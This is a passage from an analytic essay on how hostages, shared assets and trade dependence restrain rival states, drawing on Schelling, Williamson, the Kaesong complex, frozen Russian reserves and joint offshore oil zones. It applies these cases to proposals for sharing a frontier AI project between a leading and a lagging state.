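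Suppose the partner cuts off new chips after a seizure, and a fifth of the host's chips fail or are retired each year. The host would still have about 95% of its chips after three months and about half after three years. The cutoff would therefore hurt a host that wanted to run the project for years, but it would do almost nothing to stop one that needed only a few more months to gain a decisive advantage.

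The host might also find another supplier. After Nexperia's Chinese plants lost their European wafers, their managers began looking for replacements in the last quarter of 2025 and had reached trial production with Chinese manufacturers by August 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The managers expected their three main product lines to be independent of foreign wafers by the end of the year. Nexperia's chips are old and simple, and replacing the most advanced AI chips would take far longer. But the host's dependence protects a partner only until the host can replace it, and an AI project that can help design chips and factories could make that happen sooner.

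## Hostage exchange, the Kaesong complex and frozen Russian reserves

When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, China could retaliate because part of the business was on Chinese territory. Rivals have sometimes created this kind of mutual exposure on purpose. In economics, a hostage is an asset that its owner puts in a partner's power, so that the owner can lose it by breaking a promise. North Korea stood to lose the wages its workers earned at South Korean factories in Kaesong, and Russia stood to lose its central bank's money in Western accounts. North Korea still shelled a South Korean island, and Russia still invaded Ukraine.

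### Schelling on exchanged hostages

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling looked for ways to make agreements work between parties who do not trust each other and have no court to turn to. He drew on examples from the ancient world, where rivals exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show it was not poisoned, and even exchanged spies to give each other authentic information.

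In a deliberately outlandish example, he argued that if every American five-year-old attended kindergarten in Russia, there would be no chance of the United States starting a nuclear war there. Each new class would have to arrive before the previous one went home, so that an attack on Russia would always put American children at risk.

Schelling then pointed out that the children don't have to be moved, because nuclear weapons already put each country's population within the other's reach. A stable balance of terror therefore amounts to an exchange of all conceivable hostages. The balance is stable only if neither side can use a surprise attack to destroy the other's power to retaliate. An AI system that made such an attack possible for its owner would free the owner's population from danger while leaving the rival's exposed.

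He also saw a weakness in the method, since the holder cannot know how much the owner values the hostage. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may not reassure the enemy, who might suspect that the king dislikes her. Washington would have a similar problem if a Chinese state fund bought shares in an American AI company, because it could see what the fund had paid but not how much Beijing's leaders would mind losing the money.

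### Williamson's model of hostages in trade

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to ordinary business in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and restated his model in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In the model, a seller must decide whether to buy a machine that is useful only for one customer's orders. If the customer cancels, the seller has wasted the money.

Suppose the machine costs 10 and making the product costs another 30. The order is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the buyer, who learns the exact figure only after the seller has bought the machine. Without a hostage, the seller has to charge 50 to break even, because the buyer will cancel whenever the order is worth less than the price, which is half the time. If the buyer posts a bond of 10 as a hostage, which the seller keeps after a cancellation, the seller can break even at a price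 of 40. The buyer then cancels only when the order is worth less than the 30 it costs to make. The buyer's average gain rises from 12.5 to 14.5.

This result holds only if the seller values the bond as much as the buyer does. If the bond were a keepsake worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, the seller would have to charge about 45.5. The buyer's average gain would then fall to 10.8, which is less than with no bond.

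But a seller who values the bond may try to keep it dishonestly, by provoking a cancellation or claiming one on a technicality. When the hostage serves only to show that the buyer is reliable, Williamson instead advised choosing one the seller will be less tempted to keep. In his example, a king who cherishes two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because the other court will want her less.

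Rival states are more like the king than the buyer, because money would not make up for a destroyed AI project or a lost war. A hostage between states mainly has to prevent an attack, so the risk that the holder will seize it matters more than its value as compensation.

### When a hostage deters

Suppose a state would gain g from an attack and has a hostage worth h in its rival's hands. Let r be the chance of losing the hostage if it attacks, and s the chance of losing it even if it behaves well. The attack does not pay if

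(r − s)h > g.

This extends the rule in Patell and Guest's model, that a penalty must be at least as large as the gain from betrayal, by subtracting the chance that the holder will take the hostage whatever the owner does. The table uses invented figures for an attack that would gain 30.

| Hostage | Worth to its owner | Chance of losing it after an attack | Chance of losing it anyway | Expected penalty for attacking |
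|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 90% | 10% | 16 |
| Large | 40 | 90% | 10% | 32 |
| Large, and the holder covets it | 40 | 90% | 50% | 16 |
| Large, but the owner can withdraw it first | 40 | 20% | 10% | 4 |

Only the second hostage deters the attack. The small one would not deter it even if its loss were certain, because the attacker would lose 20 and gain 30.

In the third case the hostage is large enough, but the holder is too likely to take it without provocation. Suppose good relations are worth 15 to the holder and would end if it seized the hostage. A holder that could get only 5 from the hostage would leave it alone, while one that could get 35 would take it and come out 20 ahead. An owner that expects to lose the hostage anyway has less to lose by attacking. The fourth hostage fails because the owner can bring it home shortly before attacking, so it is not at risk when the promise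 matters. Schelling's kindergarten classes had to overlap to prevent this.

### The Kaesong Industrial Complex

The Kaesong Industrial Complex was in North Korea, just across the border from South Korea. South Korean companies began production there in December 2004, making clothes, shoes and simple electronic parts. By the end of 2015 about 125 of them employed nearly 55,000 North Koreans, with around 800 South Koreans on site. The companies and their government had invested about 1 trillion won, or roughly $850 million. North Korea received about $120 million in 2015, mostly in wages, which the companies paid to the state instead of the workers.

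Each side held something of the other's. North Korea physically controlled the factories and the South Korean managers. In 2009 it detained an engineer for 137 days, accusing him of slandering its political system and encouraging a waitress to defect. South Korea supplied the electricity, raw materials and customers, and could stop North Korea's income from the complex at any time by withdrawing.

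North Korea attacked the South twice in 2010 without losing that income. In March a torpedo sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. An international team of investigators blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. In May South Korea banned nearly all trade with the North outside Kaesong. In November North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. The complex stayed open, and its North Korean workforce grew from about 42,600 to 46,300 over the year.

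The wages therefore did little to restrain North Korea. Seoul could have stopped them, but closing the complex would have ruined South Korean businesses and might have endangered the managers. When Seoul exempted Kaesong after the sinking of the Cheonan, it showed Pyongyang that r was low. Even if closure had been certain, the penalty would have been modest, since $120 million was about 0.4% of North Korea's national income by South Korean estimates.

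The presence of South Korean managers at Kaesong may have made South Korea more careful, though the evidence is weak. South Korea returned artillery fire at Yeonpyeong but did not escalate further. Two other factors could also explain its restraint: American officials were urging it, and Seoul, a city of about 10 million people, is within range of North Korean artillery. In Schelling's terms, the population of Seoul was already a hostage, and a much larger one than the staff at Kaesong.

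In April 2013, after its third nuclear test and new United Nations sanctions, North Korea blocked South Koreans from entering the Kaesong complex and then withdrew all its workers, giving up its own income to put pressure on Seoul. South Korea's defence minister said that the armed forces had plans to rescue the managers if necessary, which shows how a hostage can also become a reason to fight. The last seven South Koreans left on 3 May, after Seoul paid about $13 million in wages and taxes that the North said it was owed. The complex reopened in September after both sides agreed not to let politics interrupt it again.

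That promise lasted less than two and a half years. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in January 2016 and launched a long-range rocket in February. On 10 February the South Korean government suspended the complex, saying the wages were helping to pay for weapons. A South Korean review later found no firm evidence for that claim. The next day North Korea expelled the remaining South Koreans, froze their companies' assets and put the site under military control. When it tested another bomb in September, Seoul could no longer respond by withholding wages.

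The timing of the seizure fits the condition that the holder gains little from keeping the hostage. For eleven years North Korea could have seized the factories, but it did so only after the South ended the payments. Seizing them earlier would have stopped the wages, and the factories would have produced much less without southern electricity and customers. South Korean officials have since accused the North of running some of the factories without permission.

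The complex has never reopened. In 2020 North Korea blew up an office there that the two governments had used for talks. In September 2026 a Seoul court ordered the North to pay 44.6 billion won ($32.6 million) for the damage, in the first case the South Korean government had brought directly against it (Kim, 2026, *North Korea ordered to pay $32 million for destroying inter-Korean office*). Seoul has no obvious way to collect the money. On the tenth anniversary of the closure, South Korea's Unification Ministry called the suspension "self-inflicted" and blamed both conservative and progressive governments for failing to restart the complex (Kim, 2026, *Seoul laments 'self-inflicted' closure of joint industrial park with North Korea*).

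The balance of power shifted towards North Korea in these years as its nuclear arsenal grew. Neither South Korea nor the United States attacked to stop this, but Kaesong probably contributed little to their restraint. South Korea's investment there was worth less than 0.1% of its annual output. A hostage of that size might discourage a border skirmish but would matter very little in a decision about nuclear weapons.

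### The Russian central bank's reserves

Size was less of a problem with the Russian reserves. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its central bank had about $640 billion in gold and foreign currency. Within days Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of it, equal to about a sixth of Russia's annual output. Most of the frozen money was in the European Union, largely at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

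Moscow apparently did not expect the freeze. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a month later that nobody forecasting Western sanctions could have imagined it. He may have been trying to make the West look lawless, so the central bank's holdings are better evidence. Between 2017 and the start of 2022, the bank cut the dollar's share of its reserves from about 46% to 11%, while keeping about a third in euros. It seems to have prepared for American sanctions and assumed that Europe would not join in. Western governments had not frozen the reserves after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and before the invasion their public warnings focused on banks, technology exports and a gas pipeline.

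The United States had frozen Afghanistan's reserves only six months earlier, so Moscow had a recent precedent. It may have thought Western governments would not treat a large economy the same way. It may also have accepted the risk, since moving that much money would have been slow and would have given some warning of the invasion.

If Moscow put the chance of a freeze at 10%, the expected loss was $30 billion of the $300 billion at stake. To deter an attack that Russia's leaders valued at $100 billion, the chance would have had to exceed one in three. If they also expected to get half the money back in a later settlement, it would have had to exceed two in three. The $100 billion figure is only an illustration, and President Putin may have put a far higher value on controlling Ukraine.

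The reserves are an imperfect test of hostage exchange, because Russia kept them in the West to pay for trade and support the rouble, and the governments that could freeze them were not the one under attack. Ukraine's army and its ties with NATO were growing stronger, but gradually. The risk of losing $300 billion therefore failed to prevent a war even without the sudden shift in power that people expect from AI.

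### Frozen but not confiscated

In late 2026 Russia still legally owned the reserves but could not use them. The European Union used to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, but in December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite. That month its leaders failed to agree on a plan to lend the assets to Ukraine, mainly because Belgium feared it would be liable if Russia won in court. They instead borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine on the EU's own credit.

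The two sides have since sued each other repeatedly. The Moscow Times reported in *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) that a Moscow court had ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and that Euroclear had asked a Belgian court to block the ruling. The Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, described the Moscow case as still in progress in an article published the same day, *Что известно об иске бельгийского депозитария Euroclear к Банку России* (2026). In September, Russia's central bank challenged the EU regulation that stops it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

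The Russian central bank's lawyers told a Brussels court in November that EU officials had rewritten a regulation over the summer to suit Euroclear. They asked the court to send a bailiff to seize documents from the company's headquarters (The Brussels Times, *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents*, 2026). None of these cases had released the money.

Europe has reasons both to keep the money frozen and to avoid confiscating it. Euroclear earned €3.6 billion from the assets in the period covered by *Euroclear получил 3,6 млрд евро от замороженных российских активов* (Москва 24, 2026), 6% less than a year earlier. Since 2024 the EU has taken most of these profits to help Ukraine, and the G7 countries have lent Ukraine about $50 billion, which they intend to recover from the profits. If the assets were returned, they would need another source of repayment. But Euroclear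 depends on the confidence of foreign clients. Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said in November that the push to use the assets had made international investors doubt the EU's commitment to the rule of law (Sputnik, *Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets*, 2026).

The freeze could still give Russia a reason to end the war, but only if Moscow believed that peace would bring the money back. The EU has tied the release to compensation for Ukraine, and estimates of the damage are well above $300 billion. If Moscow expects never to recover the money, r and s are both close to 100%, and the expected penalty for continuing to fight is close to zero. Using the assets to compensate Ukraine is easy to justify, but it conflicts with using them as leverage over Russia.

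Other governments now know that Western countries are willing to freeze a major power's reserves. Any Chinese assets in the West are therefore better hostages than Russia's were, because Beijing would expect to lose them after an attack. But Beijing also has a reason to keep fewer assets there, and to hesitate before buying a large share of an AI project in the United States.

### Which stakes in an AI project are hostages

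A stake in a joint AI project works as a hostage only if its owner would lose it by attacking and the state holding it would not profit from taking it. The usual proposals vary widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

| Laggard's stake | Would it lose the stake by attacking? | Would the leader profit from taking it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a company in the leader's country | Probably, through confiscation | Yes, it would keep the profits |
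| A copy of the weights on the laggard's own computers | No | The leader cannot take it |
| Researchers at the leader's laboratory | Only if they were still there | Yes, while it needed their skills |
| A public service that runs on the leader's computers | Yes | A little, by reusing the computers |

Holding a copy of the weights can make the leader's success less frightening to the laggard, as the joint laboratory proposal intends, but it does not increase what the laggard would lose by attacking. It might even make an attack more attractive, because a laggard that destroyed the leader's data centres would still have its own copy and could end up in a stronger position.

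A government planning an attack could first recall its researchers, which would leave the same gap as a kindergarten class that goes home before the next one arrives. A sudden recall would at least alert the leader. The fourth stake most resembles Williamson's ugly princess. If the leader's computers ran a model for Chinese hospitals, for example, China would lose a valuable service by attacking, while the United States would gain little by shutting it down. But a government that feared a cut-off would probably keep a backup at home, which would make the hostage less valuable.

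Shares have the opposite problem, because a leader that confiscates them keeps the profits it owed the laggard. If a project's value grows from 100 to 1,000, a laggard with a 20% share would lose 200 by attacking, but the leader would gain 200 by confiscating the share. Placing the shares in escrow with a neutral holder would reduce that temptation, but the holder would have to withstand pressure from both governments. Euroclear, a private company in a small country, had to obey when the EU ordered the freeze.

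## Joint oil and gas zones in disputed seas

In most of the earlier cases, the shared asset stood on one state's territory, so that state could seize it. At sea, two states sometimes claim the same stretch of seabed, and neither is clearly the host. Since the 1970s, some states with overlapping claims have created joint development zones, in which they share any oil and gas without settling who owns the seabed. None of the zones described here led to a war, but few of the states involved were close to war when they signed.

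### How a zone works

Oil companies are reluctant to drill where a rival government might declare their licence void. If one state drills near the middle of the disputed area, its wells may draw gas from the other side. A joint zone deals with both problems by giving companies rights that both governments recognise.

The *Agreement between Japan and the Republic of Korea Concerning Joint Development* (1974; full text in "The World and Japan" Database) has most of the usual parts of a joint development treaty. Under a "without prejudice" clause, nothing in the treaty settles who owns the seabed or weakens either state's claim. Straight lines between twenty listed points mark out the area, which the governments can divide into subzones. In each subzone, Japan licenses one company and South Korea another, and the two companies split the output and costs equally. Each government treats its company's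 half of the output as if it came from its own seabed, and may not tax the other's company.

One of the two companies, the operator, runs all the work in the subzone. If the companies cannot agree on an operator and talks between the governments also fail, the companies draw lots. Malaysia and Thailand instead chose a joint authority, which acts for both governments and signs contracts with oil companies. A joint authority takes longer to set up, but the work does not depend on each state continuing to license its own company.

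Setting ownership aside makes the most sense when both states expect a long dispute. Suppose a field is worth 100 today and the interest rate is 5%. For a state that expects to win half the field after twenty years, that prospect is worth about 19 today, while an equal share now is worth 50. Even a state that expects to win 90% does better by sharing equally now, unless it would win within about twelve years.

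### Malaysia and Thailand

Malaysia and Thailand disagreed about whether a tiny Thai rock, Ko Losin, should affect their boundary in the Gulf of Thailand. In 1979 they signed a memorandum that created a joint zone of about 7,250 square kilometres for fifty years, in which they share the costs and benefits equally. If they still have no agreed boundary by then, the arrangement continues.

Malaysia and Thailand needed eleven years after their 1979 memorandum to agree on how the joint authority would work, partly because Thailand had already licensed companies in the area and the two countries used different kinds of oil contract. Under the 1990 agreement, a contractor pays the authority 10% of output as a royalty, uses up to half of output to recover its costs, and splits the rest equally with the authority. If the output is worth 100 and costs take the full 50, the authority receives 10 in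 royalty and 20 from the split, a total of 30, or 15 for each government. Gas began to flow in 2005, twenty-six years after the memorandum.

Both governments have kept to the equal split. They were both members of ASEAN, and their forces had cooperated against communist guerrillas along the land border. Neither was gaining on the other fast enough to make the gas a security concern.

### The Timor Sea

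Australia was much stronger than East Timor throughout their dispute. In 1972 it agreed a seabed boundary with Indonesia that left a gap opposite East Timor, then a Portuguese colony. Indonesia invaded the colony in 1975. In 1989 Australia and Indonesia signed the Timor Gap Treaty, which split revenue from the central part of the gap equally between them. The East Timorese had no say in the treaty and received none of the revenue.

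That treaty ended after East Timor voted to leave Indonesia in 1999. In March 2002, two months before the new state became independent as Timor-Leste, Australia stopped accepting compulsory rulings by international courts on its maritime boundaries. On independence day the two governments signed a treaty that gave Timor-Leste 90% of the revenue from a joint area, but only 20.1% of Greater Sunrise, the largest undeveloped field, was inside that area. In 2006 they agreed to share the field's revenue equally and to postpone the boundary question for fifty years.

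| Agreement | Timor-Leste's share of revenue from the joint area | Its share of revenue from Greater Sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | None (Indonesia had half) | None |
| 2002 | 90% | About 18% |
| 2006 | 90% | 50% |
| 2018 | The boundary replaced the joint area | 70% or 80% |

In 2013 Timor-Leste asked arbitrators to declare the 2006 treaty invalid, accusing Australia of bugging Timorese government offices during the negotiations. Australian agents then raided the office of Timor-Leste's lawyer and took documents. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and to stop interfering in Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers.

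Timor-Leste could not force Australia into court over the boundary, but the law of the sea convention let it demand conciliation, in which a panel makes non-binding recommendations. It did so in 2016, when Australia was urging China to respect an international ruling on the South China Sea and could not easily refuse to take part. The treaty that followed in 2018 drew a boundary mostly along the median line, which is equally far from both coasts. It also gives Timor-Leste 70% of the revenue from the Greater Sunrise gas field if the gas comes ashore in Timor-Leste and 80% if it goes to Australia, but the field has not yet produced any gas.

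Timor-Leste therefore improved its share even though it had no prospect of winning a fight. This is encouraging for a weak partner, but Australia could afford to lose the money, and a richer Timor-Leste would not threaten it. The earlier treaties also proved fragile. A fifty-year promise to leave the boundary alone lasted about ten years because Timor-Leste came to believe that Australia had cheated.

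### China and Japan in the East China Sea

In June 2008 China and Japan announced an understanding on gas in the East China Sea. They would jointly explore a block of about 2,700 square kilometres across the median line, and Japanese companies could invest in the Chunxiao field, which China was already developing on its own side. Both parts needed further agreements. Negotiators met once, in July 2010. China broke off the talks that September, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands.

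China kept building structures west of the median line after the understanding. *外交青書2026* (2026), the annual diplomatic report of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts 22, four of which predate the understanding. China added twelve between 2013 and 2016 and two in 2022, and Japan detected work on four more in 2025 and 2026. The two countries' leaders agreed in 2019 to carry out the understanding, but Japan is still asking China to reopen the talks.

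China's economy and navy grew quickly in these years, and it needed Japan's agreement less. It already controlled the producing field and could develop its own side alone, so it lost little by leaving the understanding unfinished. Japan has protested but has not attacked the platforms. They stand on China's side even of the boundary Japan claims, and the gas beneath them is worth far less than a war would cost.

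The understanding did not calm the wider dispute either. Chinese coast guard ships sailed near the disputed islands on a record 357 days in 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### Japan and South Korea after 1985

South Korea claimed a large area south of its coast in 1970, arguing that the seabed there was a natural extension of the Korean peninsula. Japan objected, and the two governments chose to develop the area together instead of fixing a boundary, according to JoongAng Ilbo's *Continental Shelf Agreement Emerges as a New Variable in Korea-Japan Relations*. They signed the agreement in January 1974, during the first oil crisis. The zone covers 82,557 square kilometres, about the size of Austria, and most of it is closer to Japan than to South Korea.

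In 1985 the International Court of Justice decided a case between Libya and Malta by giving more weight to distance from the coast than to the shape of the seabed. Under that approach, Japan would receive most of the zone. The Asia Business Daily's *'7 Gwanggu Joint Development' at a Crossroads... Korea-Japan Meeting After 39 Years* dates Japan's loss of interest to this change. The treaty requires a joint commission to meet every year, but its September 2024 meeting was the first since 1985 (The Korea Times, 2024).

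Japan could stop the work without breaking the treaty, because exploration needs a company from each state and the commission can decide only by agreement. South Korea chose its national oil company to explore in 2020, but Japan did not name a partner. South Korea could have gone to arbitration, though an arbitrator could hardly have forced a reluctant company to search for oil.

The change in the law is probably only part of the explanation. On the figures used earlier, a 90% share of a field in 2028 was worth only about 11 in 1985, compared with 50 for an equal share at once. If Japan had expected to find much oil, it would have done better to drill than to wait. Companies had already drilled several wells without finding a field worth developing, and nobody has found one since. By 2025 the wait was only three years, and the 90% share was worth about 78. Japan now has more reason to leave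 than it did in 1985, although it would still have to negotiate a boundary afterwards.

The treaty's initial fifty-year term ends in June 2028, but the treaty continues until one side ends it with three years' written notice. News reports often wrongly describe it as expiring in 2028. Either government has been able to give notice since 22 June 2025 (The Korea Times, 2025). There is no sign that either had done so by early December 2026, so the zone should last until at least December 2029.

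Seoul wants to keep the treaty and, according to SCMP, fears that Tokyo will end it and claim more of the area. Japan's 2026 diplomatic report does not mention the zone in its pages on South Korea. The wider relationship is good. *South Korea, Japan agree to boost energy cooperation* (Jones, 2026) reported that the two countries' leaders promised closer cooperation on energy in May 2026, and their ministries followed with METI's *Joint Press Release on the Enhancement of Cooperation on Energy Security* (2026). In August, *アジア大洋州地域外交* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) also described relations as good. Ending the treaty would put these good relations at risk and might encourage China, which protested against the zone in the 1970s, to press its own claim, but the zone may depend on good relations more than it helps to maintain them.

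The fixed term has helped too. In August 2019, during a dispute over Japanese export controls, South Korea gave notice that it would end an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan. It suspended the notice three months later and withdrew it in 2023. Neither government could have left the seabed treaty during the dispute, because the treaty did not allow either to leave before 2028. A long term can keep an angry partner from revoking a stake, but it does not guarantee that the stake will be worth anything, as Japan's inactivity shows.

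### The 2005 survey and the Philippine Supreme Court

In March 2005 the state oil companies of China, the Philippines and Vietnam agreed to survey about 143,000 square kilometres of the South China Sea together. They would use sound waves to map the rock beneath the seabed, share the costs and own the data jointly. The agreement did not divide any oil, and each government kept its claims.

Critics in Manila objected that the area included waters that belonged to the Philippines alone. The agreement expired in 2008, and that year members of the Philippine Congress asked the Supreme Court to strike it down. The Philippine constitution reserves the exploration of natural resources for the state, which may work with companies that are at least 60% Filipino-owned. Foreign companies can take part only under narrow exceptions, including agreements that the president signs and reports to Congress.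 The companies argued that a survey was not exploration. In January 2023 the court disagreed and declared the agreement void.

The survey had ended more than fourteen years before the ruling, so the ruling mainly limits what a future president can offer. Constitutional objections had already contributed to the end of separate oil and gas talks with China in 2022. A foreign partner therefore has to ask whether the other government has the legal power to grant a stake, as well as whether it will keep its word. Malaysia and Thailand reduced this risk by passing laws to establish their joint authority. If an American president promised China a share in an AI project without the support of Congress, opponents could challenge the promise in court, and the next president could reverse it.

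The survey did not restrain China for long. In 2012, after a standoff with Philippine ships, China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims.

### Who agrees to share

*Beyond Territorial Disputes in the South China Sea* (2013), edited by Robert Beckman and colleagues, compares these agreements and links successful zones to good relations, political will and a shared need for energy. Zones seem to last longer when they are backed by detailed rules and domestic laws in both countries. But states that are on good terms and able to pass such laws together are unlikely to fight even without a zone.

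This selection effect can make joint zones look much more useful than they are. Suppose friendly pairs of states have a 1% chance of war over some period, hostile pairs have a 20% chance, and sharing a zone changes neither. If 90% of the pairs that sign are friendly, their average chance of war is 2.9%. If only 30% of the pairs that do not sign are friendly, their average is 14.3%. The signers would appear nearly five times safer even though the zones had no effect.

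Comparing how the same country fares with different partners offers a partial check. Thailand has a working zone with Malaysia. It also signed a memorandum with Cambodia in 2001 that was meant to lead to a joint zone, but the two never created one, and they fought on their land border in 2025. Japan signed a binding treaty with South Korea, another American ally, but reached only an understanding with China. Both countries shared with the partner they already got on with. This fits the selection effect, although two comparisons cannot rule out some benefit from sharing.

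| Arrangement | Who held the asset | Who could end or block the stake | Shift in bargaining power | Attack or seizure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Thailand | Contractors of the joint authority | Neither alone during the fifty years | Small | None |
| Australia and Timor-Leste | Contractors in the joint area | Either, under the 2006 treaty | Towards Timor-Leste, through law and publicity | None |
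| China and Japan | China | China, by not negotiating | Towards China | None |
| Japan and South Korea | Nobody, as no field was found | Either, by not licensing a company | Towards Japan, through law | None |
| China, the Philippines and Vietnam | Three state companies, which owned the data | Any of the three, and national courts | Towards China | China took Scarborough Shoal |

War over offshore oil is also rare where states have no joint zone. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding argues that states hardly ever start major wars to seize oil, because conquered fields are hard to run and foreign investors stay away. If she is right, we would expect peace between states that share a zone even if the zone did nothing to prevent war.

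### Why an AI project would be harder to share

Oil revenue rarely changes who would win a war, so for most gas fields L in the inequality given earlier, the loss a state suffers if its rival comes to dominate, is close to zero. If a state would lose more than it gained by attacking, it holds back even without a share. Suppose instead that it expected a gain of 10 from seizing a field worth 100. With a half share, it would hold back if it saw more than a 20% chance that its partner would honour the share. If L were 100, as in the first AI example, that chance would have to be more than 73%. Malaysia's and Thailand's good behaviour is therefore evidence about the easier case, where L is close to zero.

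Oil also stays in the ground while governments argue. Japan's delay kept South Korea from exploring, but Japan could not have pumped the oil secretly because its rigs would have been visible. In a joint AI project, a partner that blocked the shared work could continue developing AI at home. A mutual veto, which does little harm at sea, would therefore favour the state with the stronger national AI programme.

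Japan's conduct after 1985 is the closest parallel to the AI problem, because Japan's prospects improved after it had agreed to equal shares. It stayed in the treaty but stopped doing the joint development work. The leading state in a shared AI project could do the same by sending its best researchers elsewhere or finding reasons to postpone each model release, and the lagging state would have no clear breach to punish.

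The seabed treaty's deadlock rules offer a partial remedy. A contract between the two companies takes effect unless a government objects within two months, and drawing lots decides the operator. An AI agreement could similarly deliver each new set of model weights to both partners on a fixed date unless both agreed to wait. Neither partner could then delay a delivery simply by doing nothing, but the leader could still keep its best work out of the project.

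## Shared infrastructure as a means of coercion and a target

Japan could stall its joint seabed zone with South Korea by doing nothing, but it could not use the zone to pressure South Korea, because the zone was producing no oil or gas. By contrast, a state that relies every day on a pipeline, payment system or supply chain has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever controls it, but also a reason to fear being cut off.

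### Expected trade and the fear of being cut off

Political scientists disagree about which of these reasons matters more. Snyder's *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016) sets out the two main views. Liberals hold that trade promotes peace by giving states more to lose from war. Realists reply that depending on another country makes a state vulnerable, and that it may try to escape this dependence by seizing the resources and markets it needs.

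In his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that trade can encourage either peace or war, depending on what a state expects. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to stay peaceful, but one that expects its partner to cut it off may decide to fight while it still can.

Copeland describes a country that produces 100 without trade and 110 with it (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). Because the country has specialised, its output would fall to 85 if its partner stopped trading. Liberals count only the gain of 10 and realists only the fall from 100 to 85, but the country's full dependence is the sum of the two, 25.

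If p is the chance of a cut-off, the country can expect 110 − 25p. To extend Copeland's example, suppose that a war to seize the supplies it needs would leave it with a net 95. War then becomes the better choice once p exceeds 60%. Trade could still be at full volume then, so statistics from just before the war would show close economic ties between the two countries.

Copeland's best-known case is Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer. Japanese leaders knew that their economy might eventually recover, but that in the meantime the United States and the Soviet Union, which had their own oil, would overtake Japan in regional military power. Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy and moved decisively towards war in late November, when it had little American trade left to lose and it was clear that President Roosevelt would not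 relent.

Lehmann (2009) argues that the American embargo on Japan was deliberate and followed a long policy of managing Japan's economic weaknesses. If so, Japan was right to fear its dependence. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, note that in the usual theories a leading country attacks a follower that is catching up, whereas in 1941 Japan, the follower, attacked. A country that is behind in AI and has lost access to advanced chips could reason as Japan did, although China can make some chips of its own.

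A secure oil supply might not have kept Japan at peace. Copeland himself thinks Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, and that Roosevelt kept the sanctions to prevent this because he needed Soviet forces to fight Hitler. If so, the embargo affected Japan's choice of target more than its decision to attack.

Copeland surveyed 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in almost 87% of the cases he counted. Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer in the roundtable, objects that this sample leaves out rivals who settled into peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. He also points out that assassinations and other pressures had left Japan with unusually uncompromising leaders, many of whom expected to lose the war they started, and that different leaders might not have started it. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic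 Theory of War*, add that the theory does not explain where expectations about trade come from, so it is hard to use for prediction.

### What the statistics show

Many statistical studies have found less conflict between countries that trade more with each other. Some found the opposite, but one prominent example did not control for the distance between countries. Neighbours both trade more and fight more, so omitting distance can make trade appear to increase conflict.

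Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, distinguished trade between two countries from each country's trade with everyone else. In their model, a dispute leads to fighting when negotiations fail. Negotiations can fail because each side knows more about how it would fare in a war than the other side does. Fighting is less likely the more the two countries would lose by it. Trade between them increases that loss, while trade with other countries reduces it because each can replace some of what it used to buy from the other.

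They tested this on military disputes between 1950 and 2000, from shows of force to wars with more than 1,000 military deaths. The main estimate uses 223,788 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. It relates disputes to trade four years earlier and controls for factors including distance, alliances, democracy and past conflict. The table gives the results for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

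| Trade levels assumed for 2000 | Estimated chance of a military dispute |
|---|---|
| Actual levels | 4.46% |
| Trade between the pair at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with other countries at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

The growth of trade since 1970 had therefore raised the risk for close neighbours by about a fifth. The effect was much smaller for countries further apart.

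The finding about trade with other countries held up in nearly all the tests. But the peaceful effect of trade between the pair was only marginally significant in the main estimate, and it disappeared when the same two countries were compared at different times. Martin and colleagues attribute this to poor trade data on countries in conflict, which is plausible but leaves the benefit uncertain.

If the model is right, a stake restrains its owner most when the owner has no good alternative to it. A laggard with shares in AI projects in several countries would lose less by attacking one of them. But the estimates concern ordinary goods, which rarely give one trading partner the power to dominate the other.

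### Hubs, SWIFT and Iran

The route trade takes can matter as much as its volume. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because new users join the network that already has the most users and a central system is cheaper to run. Once everyone uses that system, nobody wants to be the only one to leave.

A government with authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut off other users, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require suitable domestic laws as well as control of the hub.

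Their main example is the financial messaging system SWIFT, which began as a case of shared ownership. In the early 1970s, European and some American banks feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was building. They set up SWIFT as a cooperative and put its headquarters near Brussels to keep it out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016, about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries were using it to send payment instructions.

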